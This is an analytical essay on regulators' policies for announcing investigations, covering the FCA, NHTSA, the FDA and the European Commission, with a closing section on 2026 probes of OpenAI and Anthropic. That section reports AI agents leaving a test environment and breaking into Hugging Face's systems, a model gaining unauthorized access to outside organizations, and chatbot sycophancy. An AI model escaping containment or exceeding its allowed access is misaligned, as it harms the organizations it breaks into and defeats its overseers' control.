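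The longer an investigation lasts, the worse its effects on the firm. Of the 36 operations that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) closed in the year to March 2026, only 7 had lasted less than two years, and 15 had lasted more than five. These figures do not separate dropped cases from those that ended in sanctions, and some of the long ones include years in court. The FCA is getting faster at the investigation stage. In March 2025, 19 of its 33 regulatory investigations at that stage were more than two years old, compared with 7 of 35 a year later.

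A firm can take years to recover from an investigation, even if all its customers come to believe it was innocent. Suppose a firm has 100,000 customers, loses a tenth of them each year, and replaces them with 10,000 new ones. An open investigation cuts the number of new customers by a fifth. HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement an end of term report* gives 42 months as the average length of the FCA investigations closed in 2023/24. After an investigation of that length, the firm has about 94,000 customers. Sign-ups return to normal the day the case closes, but the firm takes seven years to make up half of the shortfall. If the investigation had taken eight months, the firm would have lost about 1,300 customers.

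Charles Cannon, a securities lawyer who used to work in the SEC's enforcement division, argues in *Regulation by Delay and the SEC's Unfinished Wells Reform* (2026) that an open investigation makes it harder to raise money, strains relations with banks, and can make insurance for directors unavailable or extremely expensive. Deals fall through and key people resign. Cannon thinks agencies have a built-in tendency to let investigations drag on, because closing a case requires a supervisor's approval, gives up the chance to bring it later, and may look foolish if the suspicion turns out to be right. Leaving it open has almost no downside for the staff. Cannon proposes a presumptive limit of 180 days after a target answers the proposed charges, by which time staff would have to recommend a case, close it or get senior approval to continue.

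Cannon gives no numbers, and the one example comes from correspondence in a single case, so this is informed testimony more than evidence of how often it happens. The mechanism is plausible, and staff would have an incentive to keep cases open even if the public didn't know about them. Publicity makes the delay more harmful to the target but gives staff little more reason to hurry, unless the regulator also publishes how long its cases take.

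Disclosure can also start disputes that outlast the investigation. Solomon and Soltes found more shareholder lawsuits at companies that disclosed. TheCityUK warned that an FCA announcement would lead to many complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. It said the firm would have to pay the service's fees and hire people to handle the complaints, many of them speculative and brought by claims companies. TheCityUK worried most about small firms and start-ups, which could go out of business if they lost the confidence of a few customers or investors. It provided no data, and as a lobby group it had reason to stress the risk. But its point about size is hard to dismiss, since nearly all the evidence from share prices concerns companies big enough to be listed.

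Keeping an investigation confidential spares a firm only part of the harm. The study of 4,754 SEC investigations summarized by George Mason University found that companies under investigation spent 9.2 percent less on research and development and 4.5 percent less on capital projects. The chance that a chief executive would be replaced rose by 39 percent, and the chance for a chief financial officer was five times greater. These changes were strong even among companies that never faced enforcement, and many of the investigations never became public. The findings don't undermine Solomon and Soltes's comparison, because the companies in it that did not disclose were also under investigation.

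### Why a regulator may drop a case against a firm that broke the rules

Some of the uncharged firms discussed so far are surely victims, but others may not be innocent. A regulator may close a case because the evidence is too thin to win in court or because its staff are too busy to find more.

The best evidence concerns regulators' workload. Bonsall, Holzman and Miller report in *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) that SEC offices with more open cases than usual take longer over each investigation and are less likely to bring charges. A backlog one standard deviation above the average reduced the likelihood of enforcement by 19.4 percent. When the busier offices did bring charges, they won smaller penalties. An office's workload doesn't change how the companies it investigates behaved, so some of them escaped a sanction they would have received from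 a less busy office.

*The road not taken*, a paper on SEC enforcement, explains that an agency that cannot pursue everyone will concentrate on the most serious cases with the strongest evidence and let the others go. According to Davis Polk's *SEC updates its Enforcement Manual*, the SEC now tells staff who are considering closing an investigation to ask whether private lawsuits or another regulator could deal with the conduct more appropriately. A company whose investigation closes for that reason may well have broken the law.

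Firms can also fix the problem during an investigation. The George Mason study found that companies under investigation manipulated their accounts less, and that appointing someone with accounting expertise to a senior position reduced the likelihood of enforcement by up to 8.2 percent. The study does not establish whether this reflects guilt, cooperation or a new manager correcting inherited problems.

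How many dropped cases involve a real violation depends on a number nobody knows, the share of investigated firms that broke a rule. Call it g, and let s be the share that the regulator sanctions. If it never sanctions a firm that complied, then

share of violators among dropped cases = (g − s) ÷ (1 − s)

In Solomon and Soltes's sample, regulators sanctioned 25 percent of the investigated firms. At that rate, and assuming regulators sanction only violators, the share of violators among firms whose cases are dropped depends heavily on their share among all investigated firms. If 30 percent of investigated firms are violators, only 7 percent of the dropped firms are. If 50 percent are violators, a third of the dropped firms are, and if 70 percent are, 60 percent of the dropped firms are. If a busy office sanctioned 20 percent of firms instead of 25, the share in the 50 percent case would rise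 from 33 to about 37 percent.

Investigated companies had poor returns in Blackburne and colleagues' data, which suggests that g is not very low. This evidence is weak because companies in decline may attract more attention from investigators. A middling value of g seems a reasonable guess. If so, a lasting discount on every dropped firm would be partly deserved on average, but undeserved for about two firms in three.

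Firms that are investigated and never sanctioned have no way to prove they did nothing wrong. A company that the SEC charges can fight the case and may win, but if the SEC closes an investigation without charges, the company gets no hearing or judgment. If customers or lenders still suspect it, it can show them only a letter with very little information.

### Why individuals need separate treatment

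Most shareholders lose little from a false alarm at one company because they can spread their money over many, but a person under investigation cannot spread the risk to their reputation and career. The FCA's open operations involve twice as many individuals as firms, and at least half concern possible crimes.

In the leading British case, a UK law enforcement body began investigating a listed company's activities in a foreign country in 2013. In 2016 Bloomberg published an article based on a confidential letter in which the investigators had asked authorities abroad for help. The man who ran one of the company's regional divisions, whom the courts called ZXC to protect his identity, sued for misuse of private information. The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in his favor on February 16, 2022 (Deka Chambers, *Privacy in the context of criminal investigations*, 2022).

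English courts deciding such claims first ask whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, judged by how a reasonable person in the same position would feel. If so, they weigh that privacy against the publisher's freedom of expression. The Supreme Court held that a person under criminal investigation generally has a reasonable expectation of privacy until charged. According to 5RB, the court called this a "legitimate starting point" and stressed that it was not a legal presumption, so the outcome still depends on the facts. In ZXC's case, the letter's obvious confidentiality and the way Bloomberg had obtained it counted heavily against Bloomberg, as the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains.

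The judges' main reason was the harm to innocent people. According to Irish Legal News' *UKSC*, they accepted that reporting that someone is under investigation damages that person's reputation even if no charge follows, and noted that state investigators uniformly avoid naming suspects before charge. In effect, they doubted that the public would remember the presumption of innocence. The calculations above suggest that the public is entitled to draw some inference from an investigation, but people who read a headline usually do not know how often investigators are wrong.

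The ruling concerned a criminal investigation and a news organization, not a regulator's own announcement, so it gives little direct help to a company or to someone facing a purely regulatory inquiry. National Law Review's *Privacy and Suspect Rights* (2022) notes that such cases depend heavily on their facts, and that the court did not consider cases where the alleged wrongdoing was already public by other means.

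The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not generally announce investigations into named individuals. Six of the 23 operations it opened between June and December 2025 concerned only individuals. The FCA described the bar for announcing such cases as high, and it had announced none of the six when it published the figures, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes inaugural Enforcement Watch* (2026).

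Leaving individuals' names out of an announcement protects them only if readers cannot work out who they are. Bloomberg's article was about a company's activities in the division ZXC ran as chief executive, and that was enough to draw ZXC into the story. At a small firm, or one the public associates with its founder, naming the company also identifies the individual.

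## The rules regulators use to decide when to announce

The rule a regulator follows partly determines how many firms suffer from an announcement they did not deserve. Under an exceptional circumstances test, a regulator stays silent about an investigation unless the case is unusual enough to justify an announcement. Under a public interest test, it announces an investigation whenever the listed benefits to the public outweigh the listed harms. The UK's FCA has used an exceptional circumstances test since 2001. It proposed a public interest test in 2024 but dropped it after a year of opposition.

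### Why the FCA wanted a new test

The FCA normally does not say whether it is investigating a matter. According to its *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025), it can announce an investigation in exceptional circumstances if doing so is desirable to maintain public confidence in the financial system or the market, protect consumers or investors, prevent widespread malpractice, help the investigation (for example by bringing forward witnesses), or keep the market running smoothly. It must also consider how an announcement might prejudice the people or firms under investigation.

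The five purposes would cover a large share of investigations, but most stay secret because the circumstances must also be "exceptional". The FCA opens only 10 to 12 investigations a year into the 42,000 firms it regulates, and it reasoned that a case had to stand out even among those to count as exceptional. As a result, it announced one or two a year.

This reading worked badly when many firms did the same thing wrong, because the more firms the FCA suspected, the less it could say about any of them. In 2018 the FCA began investigating firms that had advised members of the British Steel Pension Scheme to move their pensions elsewhere. It found that 46 percent of those who moved had received unsuitable advice. Steelworkers repeatedly called the FCA to ask whether they could trust their advisers. The FCA said it had many investigations open but did not name any firms. It later explained that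 this was because the scandal was exceptional but an investigation into poor investment advice was not.

In 2022 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee told the FCA to consider publishing lists of firms under investigation where it had strong grounds to think they were seriously harming consumers. The FCA responded in February 2024 with its public interest test, under which it would decide case by case whether to announce an investigation and whether to name the firm. It also promised to give updates and to disclose when it closed a case without a result. Therese Chambers, who jointly ran enforcement, said the change would "amplify the deterrent impact" of its work by showing firms which failings lead to an investigation, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA to announce open investigations as deterrent to firms*. The FCA also hoped to warn consumers, attract witnesses and answer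 questions from MPs, who regularly asked about particular cases.

### The objections

Most of the 133 responses came from firms, trade bodies and their advisers. They expected the public to treat an announcement as evidence of guilt, despite any caveats, and said a later statement closing the case would not undo the damage. Many pointed out that, by the FCA's estimate at the time, most of its cases ended without action. They also argued the test was vague because the FCA had listed factors without saying how it would weigh them.

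Some respondents thought early warnings could hurt the customers they were meant to help. A customer who leaves a fund or pension on hearing of an investigation may pay an exit charge, lock in a loss or lose valuable benefits, even though the suspected problem may not exist. This is a good objection to announcements about long-term savings, but a much weaker one where customers can stop using a service at no cost.

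Industry respondents also argued that if the FCA was speeding up its investigations, as it said, the public could wait for the result. But a faster investigation also leaves an innocent firm under suspicion for less time, so speed weakens the cases for and against early disclosure by roughly the same amount.

According to the law firm Dentons, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Jeremy Hunt, was among the politicians who questioned the plan. The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee warned that it "risks having a disproportionate effect on firms named in investigations" and complained that the FCA had published no cost-benefit analysis. The FCA replied that the law requires one only for new rules, and this was guidance about its own conduct. Its reply did not address what the plan's costs and benefits would be in practice.

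### The November 2024 revision

The FCA admitted that its proposals had come as a surprise and that it should have introduced them better. In November 2024 it published a revised version with four main changes:

- The impact on the firm would be a factor in every decision, with particular attention to small and new firms.
- A firm would have 10 business days to comment on a draft announcement and 2 more days' warning before publication, instead of a single day in total.
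- The FCA would also consider whether an announcement could seriously disrupt public confidence in the financial system or the market.
- Except to confirm what was already public, the new test would apply only to investigations opened after it took effect.

The FCA would decide first whether to announce anything, then when, and then how much to say. If its supervisors had already worked on the problem with the firm for a long time, it might announce the investigation soon after opening it. Otherwise it would probably wait at least until its usual three-month review.

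To show how this would work, the FCA reviewed two years of published outcomes and picked the four clearest cases for naming a firm. One was the British Steel investigations, which it would probably have announced around the time they opened because the firms already had public restrictions on their business. Another was Citigroup, whose mistaken trade disrupted European stock markets in May 2022. The bank had already admitted its role, and the FCA thought an early announcement would have reassured investors. The FCA published nothing until it fined the bank £27.77 million two years later.

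The accounting firm PwC had audited London Capital & Finance, an investment company that collapsed amid suspected fraud. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, routinely announces its investigations and had already named PwC and two other auditors of the company. The FCA pointed out that if it had announced its own investigation into an unnamed auditor, suspicion might have fallen on the other two. The FCA would still have waited to test the evidence before naming PwC. The remaining case involved a Coinbase subsidiary that the FCA suspected of breaking an agreed ban on taking on high-risk customers.

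Each draft announcement ended with a statement that the FCA had "not reached any conclusions" about whether the firm had broken its requirements.

The worked cases made the proposal easier to understand, but they could not test its main weakness, which was how it would have treated firms that the FCA investigated and never sanctioned. This was because the FCA chose the cases from investigations that had ended in published outcomes.

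A more useful exercise covered the 15 open investigations into regulated, listed or publicly traded firms that were not yet public and were unlikely to finish soon. The FCA would have kept quiet about 6 because they were covert or sensitive, would probably have announced 2 without naming the firm, and might have named the firm in the other 7. This suggests that a public interest test would have been a modest change for the industry as a whole, because so few firms were involved, but a significant one for any firm named.

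### The retreat

On February 6, 2025, the Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee published *Naming and shaming: how not to regulate*, its report on the plan. In March the FCA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that it would drop the public interest test for regulated firms. HSF Kramer, a law firm that had opposed the proposal, called this a "u-turn".

The FCA cited a lack of consensus as its reason and did not concede that the critics were right about the risks. It still believed that faster investigations would make naming less harmful, and said that none of its investigations into regulated firms opened since April 2023 had closed without action. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investigations averaged 42 months and most of the newer ones had had little time to finish.

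The consultation was also a poor measure of the public interest. Of the 65 responses to the revised proposal, 61 came from firms, trade bodies and advisers. Firms that might be named have good reason to hire a lawyer and respond, but the customers who would benefit from a warning do not yet know they need one.

### What the FCA may announce now

The policy that took effect on June 3, 2025, keeps the exceptional circumstances test for regulated and listed firms and adds three grounds for disclosing investigations that do not require exceptional circumstances.

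The FCA may name a person or firm it is investigating for suspected unauthorized activity, which means doing financial business without the permission, registration or approval the law requires. It may also name one it is investigating for a suspected criminal offense connected with an unregulated activity. In either case, the announcement must be desirable to warn consumers or investors or to help the investigation, and the FCA must consider the prejudice it may cause. The policy treats these firms differently because the FCA generally has no supervisory power to protect their customers, who also cannot use the ombudsman or the industry's compensation scheme.

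The FCA may also confirm that it is investigating a named person if that person, an affiliated company, or a regulator, government or public body has already disclosed the investigation. It can confirm the subject matter only as far as the earlier disclosure went. A newspaper leak does not count, although rumor can help to justify an announcement under the exceptional circumstances test. Before this change, the FCA would not normally confirm an investigation even when the firm had announced it. In June 2025, 22 of its 40 open investigations into regulated, listed or publicly traded firms were already public, 14 of them because the firms had disclosed them.

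Finally, the FCA may announce an investigation without identifying the target if this is desirable to educate people about the conduct it investigates or to encourage compliance.

The FCA dropped its promise of 10 days' notice along with the public interest test. It now says only that it may discuss a proposed announcement with the target. One of its executive directors decides whether to announce, first when the investigation opens and again at regular reviews. The FCA has also promised to report each year how many investigations it announced and then closed without action. That number will be the best test of its judgment, if it announces enough cases for the number to be meaningful.

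### How the FCA has used the new policy

The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 1* (2026) covers the 23 operations that the agency opened between June 3 and the end of 2025. The FCA confirmed three investigations that the companies had announced themselves (John Wood Group, Drax and WH Smith), described two investigations of insurers without naming the firms, and named one firm on its own initiative. It said nothing individually about the other 17, which included both of its new cases of unauthorized business, the area where it had expected the new policy to help most. It was withholding announcements for operational reasons.

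The FCA named The Claims Protection Agency (TCPA), which found people who might have been overcharged for car finance and referred them to law firms. The FCA was investigating what TCPA had told customers about likely compensation and costs, and whether it had pressured them to sign up. On August 12, 2025, TCPA had agreed to stop taking customers and to withdraw its advertising. The FCA first planned an anonymous announcement, then decided to name the firm and gave it 24 hours' notice, according to Lewis Silkin's *High Court dismisses challenge to FCA's decision to name firm in investigation* (2025).

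TCPA went to court, arguing that an anonymous announcement could be lawful but that naming the firm would be unlawful and unreasonable. Linklaters' *First challenge to FCA's new investigation publicity policy dismissed* explains that the court kept TCPA's identity secret during the case because publishing the name would have settled the dispute in the FCA's favor. In October, the judge dismissed the claim, holding that the FCA had interpreted its test correctly and that protecting consumers could reasonably outweigh the harm to the firm. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, and the FCA named TCPA on January 2, 2026, four months after telling the firm that it intended to.

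The judgment suggests that the exceptional circumstances test is more flexible than the FCA claimed while trying to replace it. Industry groups had said all along that the FCA could announce more cases under its existing policy, and they seem to have been right. In 2026 the FCA named a second company in the same market, Consultation Claims Limited, over allegations that it had signed people up without their consent and that some signatures had been forged. But the FCA still treats naming as rare. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Enforcement Watch 2* (2026) notes that the FCA called the two announcements an "unusual step". At the time, the FCA had 11 investigations open under the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

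Both announcements came after the FCA had acted to stop the suspected harm. Consultation Claims had stopped taking customers in December 2025 and written to all its existing customers, offering to let them cancel for free. By March 2026 the FCA had allowed it to resume business. In May the FCA told the company that it would announce the investigation. The FCA explained that people who had unknowingly become customers could now complain. That is a benefit, but probably a smaller one than a warning would have brought before the company changed its practices.

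The FCA can also warn customers without mentioning an investigation. When a firm agrees to stop taking new customers or to change how it operates, the agency normally publishes the restriction on its public register. Firms accepted 321 such voluntary requirements in the year to March 2026, so the FCA publishes far more restrictions than investigations. For someone choosing a firm, a notice that it cannot take new customers is more useful than one saying it is under suspicion. But customers have to think to check the register.

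It is too early to tell whether the policy has brought in more evidence. Whistleblower reports rose from 1,131 to 1,369 in the year to March 2026, but the FCA had announced so few investigations that the policy probably explains little of the increase.

### Regulators that speak earlier

Other regulators routinely publish suspicions. The closest case to AI safety is the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, which investigates self-driving cars under the same procedure as other vehicles.

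In May 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the automated driving system made by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The agency had 22 incident reports. In some, the cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles, and in others they appeared to have broken traffic laws. The notice named the company and the system, gave the number of reports, and described what the agency wanted to find out. Later that month NHTSA sent Waymo a list of questions and cited more incidents. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles to correct software that could let them hit chains and gates, and in July the agency closed the investigation.

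The investigation took 14 months, while NHTSA's current target is eight. But anyone could follow the case from the first notice to the last, and the final notice explained how the company had dealt with the problem. NHTSA typically adds in its closing notices that closing an investigation is not a finding that no defect exists, because it wants to be free to reopen the matter. Manufacturers therefore rarely get a declaration of innocence, even though the process is open.

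The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes announcements at an even earlier stage. A 2007 law requires it to publish a quarterly list of new safety information and potential signals of serious risk from its database of reported side effects. Each entry pairs a drug with a suspected harm. The FDA states that an entry does not mean it has concluded that the drug carries the risk, and that patients should not stop taking a drug because it is listed. It later updates the entry with the outcome, such as a new warning on the label or a decision that no action is necessary.

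In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals identified from the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Reporting System*, Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues (2022) followed these entries and found 603 potential signals published between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021 the FDA had resolved 413, and 335 of those (81 percent) had led to regulatory action, mostly changes to the label. Even if every unresolved signal led to no action, the share would be 56 percent, far above the rate at which SEC investigations end in enforcement.

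The comparison makes the FDA look better than it should, though, because adding a side effect to a label is a much smaller step than charging a company with fraud, and the agency can take it as a precaution. Dhodapkar and colleagues also found that published research supported only about a third of the regulatory actions they checked. The FDA's list is therefore a good predictor of what the agency will do, but a less certain guide to which drugs are dangerous. An entry on the list also does less harm to a company's reputation than an investigation into whether it broke the law, because a drug can have an unknown side effect even if its maker followed every rule.

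The European Commission announces investigations later than either US agency does. In competition cases and under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, it usually makes preliminary inquiries before opening formal proceedings. When it opens them, it publishes a press release naming the company and the suspected breaches, and stating that the opening does not prejudge the outcome and that the law sets no deadline. Opening proceedings also has legal effects. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, the Commission can then order temporary measures or accept binding promises from the company.

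The time between opening a case and deciding it varies widely. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August the Commission accepted TikTok's promise to withdraw the rewards permanently from the EU and closed the case, 105 days after opening it. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and took two years to reach its first decision, a fine of €120 million that covered only part of the case. Early publicity may have helped in the TikTok case, but the threat of suspension may have mattered more.

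Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, also announces many of its investigations of online services when it opens them and posts later developments in an online enforcement bulletin.

### The parts of an announcement policy

The regimes differ in more than how early regulators announce investigations. A regulator has to make at least seven separate choices, and a bad choice on one can undo the benefit of a good choice on another.

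| Part of the policy | What the public learns | Deterrence | Harm to firms never sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence threshold | A higher bar makes each announcement more informative, but later | Changes little if the extra checks remove mostly compliant firms | Falls, because fewer of them appear |
| Naming the firm | Customers need the name to act, but other firms do not | Naming threatens a firm's reputation; an anonymous notice only reminds firms of the rules | Anonymity protects the target but may cast suspicion on its competitors |
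| Notice to the firm | Fewer mistakes, but a later warning | Changes little | Falls if the firm can correct errors and prepare customers and lenders |
| Wording | Specific wording shows who is affected and how strong the evidence is | Other firms learn what to fix | Suspicion covers less of the business |
| Updates | Old announcements mislead fewer people | Firms see that the regulator is still working | Good news gets out, but each update repeats the suspicion |
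| Time limit | An answer comes sooner | Penalties come sooner, but some violators may escape by stalling | Suspicion lasts for less time |
| Closure notice | Customers learn that the warning has ended | May reveal how often cases fail | The firm has something to show people |

A modest evidence threshold can make announcements more accurate with little loss of deterrence. In the earlier example, the regulator investigated 200 violators and 475 compliant firms, so a named firm had a 30 percent chance of being a violator. Suppose that the regulator first conducts a three-month review, which leads it to drop 60 percent of the compliant firms and 10 percent of the violators. It then announces investigations of 180 violators and 190 compliant firms, and the chance rises to 49 percent. Deterrence hardly changes, because the gap between a violator's chance of being named and a compliant firm's chance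 shrinks only from 35 to 34 percentage points. However, customers of the violators wait three months longer for a warning, which matters most if the product can injure people.

An anonymous notice helps other firms but not customers. A policyholder cannot use the FCA's notice about two unnamed insurers to decide whether to switch. Anonymity also works badly in a small market. If a notice concerns one company in a market of fifty, each has a 2 percent chance of being the target. With four companies, the chance is 25 percent, and the three that are not under investigation also fall under suspicion.

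Advance notice lets a firm correct mistakes, and lets a listed company tell investors before the regulator does or at the same time. The FCA said it would generally be content for the company to announce first. But notice also gives the firm time to sue, as TCPA did, or to move money, and it gives insiders more time to sell shares. The FCA's discarded proposal dealt with this reasonably. It would have given firms 10 days' notice as a rule and less in extreme cases, such as apparent serious fraud.

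Regulators rely heavily on a sentence saying that they have reached no conclusions. This is accurate, but the FCA's critics doubted that readers would pay attention to it. Specific details may help more. Solomon and Soltes found that investors were better at telling strong cases from weak ones when they could see what kind of misconduct the SEC suspected. NHTSA's notices give the number of reports and the models involved, so a reader can see whether a case rests on five complaints or five hundred. The FCA's announcement about Consultation Claims gave the period under investigation, April to December 2025, so later customers can see that the allegations are probably not about them.

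Updates matter because an announcement stays in search results long after the facts have changed. In late 2025 the FCA began listing on one web page all the investigations it has announced (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). A list like this is useful if it also shows which cases have ended and how.

None of the regimes described here sets a binding time limit. Such a limit would help compliant firms about as much as a higher evidence threshold. In the example, 60 percent fewer compliant firms were named because of the three-month review. Shortening an investigation from 42 months to 16 would cut the time each named firm spends under suspicion by 62 percent. But a strict limit would encourage guilty firms to delay, so a regulator might do better to publish its reasons whenever it misses a target date.

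The closure notice is the easiest part to get right, yet the FCA's policy on it is surprisingly weak. If the FCA concludes that the concerns behind a public investigation were unwarranted, it may say so, particularly if the firm wants it to. But its guide reserves even these statements for exceptional circumstances, so a firm that the FCA has named has no right to one.

The FCA has done better in practice. When it closed its investigations of five life insurers without action, it issued press releases and stock exchange notices, just as it had when it opened them, and the press reported the closures widely. Requiring this would cost almost nothing. A closure notice could also give the reason in a standard form, for example that the evidence did not support the suspicion, the firm had fixed the problem, or the regulator had other priorities. Customers could then tell a firm that had probably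 done nothing wrong from one that the regulator had stopped pursuing.

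## How probes of AI developers became public in 2026

Between June and October 2026 the public learned of at least five official investigations of OpenAI, two of which also covered Anthropic. Newspapers first reported two of them, and US state attorneys general announced two of their own. A European commissioner confirmed the fifth but would not name the companies.

The June investigation concerned what ChatGPT tells vulnerable users. Most of the other investigations followed an incident in July. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a serious breach by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had caused it. They had left the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them and broken into Hugging Face's systems, as Arnold and Llerena recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Over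 the summer Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

### A subpoena from 42 states

On June 12 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general, led by Letitia James of New York, served OpenAI with a subpoena. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's original report, the states sought documents on advertising, health data, minors and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. They also asked about sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear.

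The Journal broke the story and OpenAI confirmed it. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general the next day but had heard from none of them when it published *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026), so the company supplied the only official account. OpenAI said that it would respond "constructively" and took the states' concerns seriously, and it described its protections for children, such as age prediction and parental controls. ABA Journal attributed the news to the company in its headline, *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

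The subpoena arrived a few days after OpenAI filed with the SEC for an initial public offering. It is probably also harder for 42 offices to agree on an announcement than for one, and a coalition has more people who might talk to a reporter.

California handled an earlier case differently. In January its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent a cease-and-desist letter to Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of people without their consent. In February he discussed the continuing investigation in an interview, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Most state attorneys general are elected and largely decide for themselves when to discuss an investigation publicly.

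### Attorneys general who announced at the start

Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Iowa's attorney general and 14 other attorneys general sent the company a letter and published it. They asked OpenAI to preserve all relevant documents, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Such a letter is not legally binding, but with it the attorneys general publicly warned OpenAI to expect legal action. Keeping a later investigation secret would also have less benefit, because the company already knew that officials wanted its records.

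Alabama, which had signed the letter, went further on August 24, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, served OpenAI with a subpoena under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Marshall announced the subpoena the same day and posted it online, where other developers and the public could read the questions.

Alabama's announcement was less careful about what the state knew. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) described an investigation into "the company's complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" and said it would examine whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure safety had broken consumer law. This wording treated the failure as fact and left open only whether it was illegal. The UK's FCA, by contrast, ended each of its draft announcements by saying that it had reached no conclusions. OpenAI had admitted the basic facts of the incident, which makes the Attorney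 General's wording easier to defend, but nobody outside the company yet knew how good its safeguards had been.

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the same incident in September. Around September 30 he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which he announced about a day later in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models should face legal consequences, and that his office would determine "if that is the case here".

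Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported on November 17 that Bonta had sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. In US law, a public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with something everyone shares, such as public health or safety. The lawsuit probably grew out of the September investigation. If so, California went from opening the investigation to suing in 7 to 11 weeks, compared with about three years for the average SEC investigation. OpenAI would have been under suspicion only briefly before California sued, and disclosing the investigation would have given the public only a couple of months' extra warning.

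Other states moved almost as fast. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Six of the eight had signed the August letter ten weeks earlier. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence. They also complained about "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections many rivals lacked and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

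Suspicion of OpenAI crossed party lines in 2026. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, while a Democrat led the coalition that issued the June subpoena. But elected officials gain from being seen to act, and the FCA's executives are not elected, so an attorney general's press release may be weaker evidence of a strong case than an FCA announcement.

### Brussels confirms the requests but not the names

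Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build the most powerful models must assess and limit the dangers those models pose. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models.

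The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed them the same week. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name them. She gave more detail in speeches on October 9 and 14, again without names. The requests covered security, outside evaluation of models, and how developers monitor their use.

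The press named the companies more than six weeks after the requests of August 24. On October 9, dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. On October 14, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described both companies as under investigation.

Virkkunen said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, and that the AI Office sent its requests after finding those documents insufficient. These accounts may describe different requests. A demand that follows an unsatisfactory answer is somewhat stronger evidence against a company than a questionnaire sent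 to every leading developer, which is almost no evidence against any one of them. When officials confirm only that they have sent "requests", readers cannot tell which kind a company has received.

Virkkunen did not name the companies, though the Commission has often named the online platforms it questions under the Digital Services Act. Withholding the names protected the companies very little, because there are few frontier developers and two of them had already disclosed incidents.

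The investigation might also end for reasons largely unrelated to safety. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the summer's incidents outside the AI Office's authority. If the Commission accepted that argument, it would close the case without action, and the public would learn nothing about how well either company had contained its models. The inquiries were still going on in late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed the Commission's questions to the two companies among its main news.

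### The FTC probe

The FTC's investigation became public at an earlier stage than the others. The New York Post reported on September 30 that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was preparing civil investigative demands that would require AI executives to hand over documents and testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation the same day (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered Walker's request for comment. The demands went out two weeks later, so the Post's source was probably close to the agency rather than a recipient.

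The FTC normally keeps its investigations non-public. It has made exceptions when the public was already alarmed, as in 2017, when it confirmed it was investigating a data breach at the credit bureau Equifax. In effect, it applies something like an exceptional circumstances test, but it has not published a list of what qualifies.

The companies had two weeks' notice of the demands, the kind of warning that some investigators worry could lead to lost evidence. The notice added little risk for OpenAI's records, because 15 states had sent the company a letter in August asking it to keep them and Alabama had subpoenaed some. The states did not send the letter to Anthropic.

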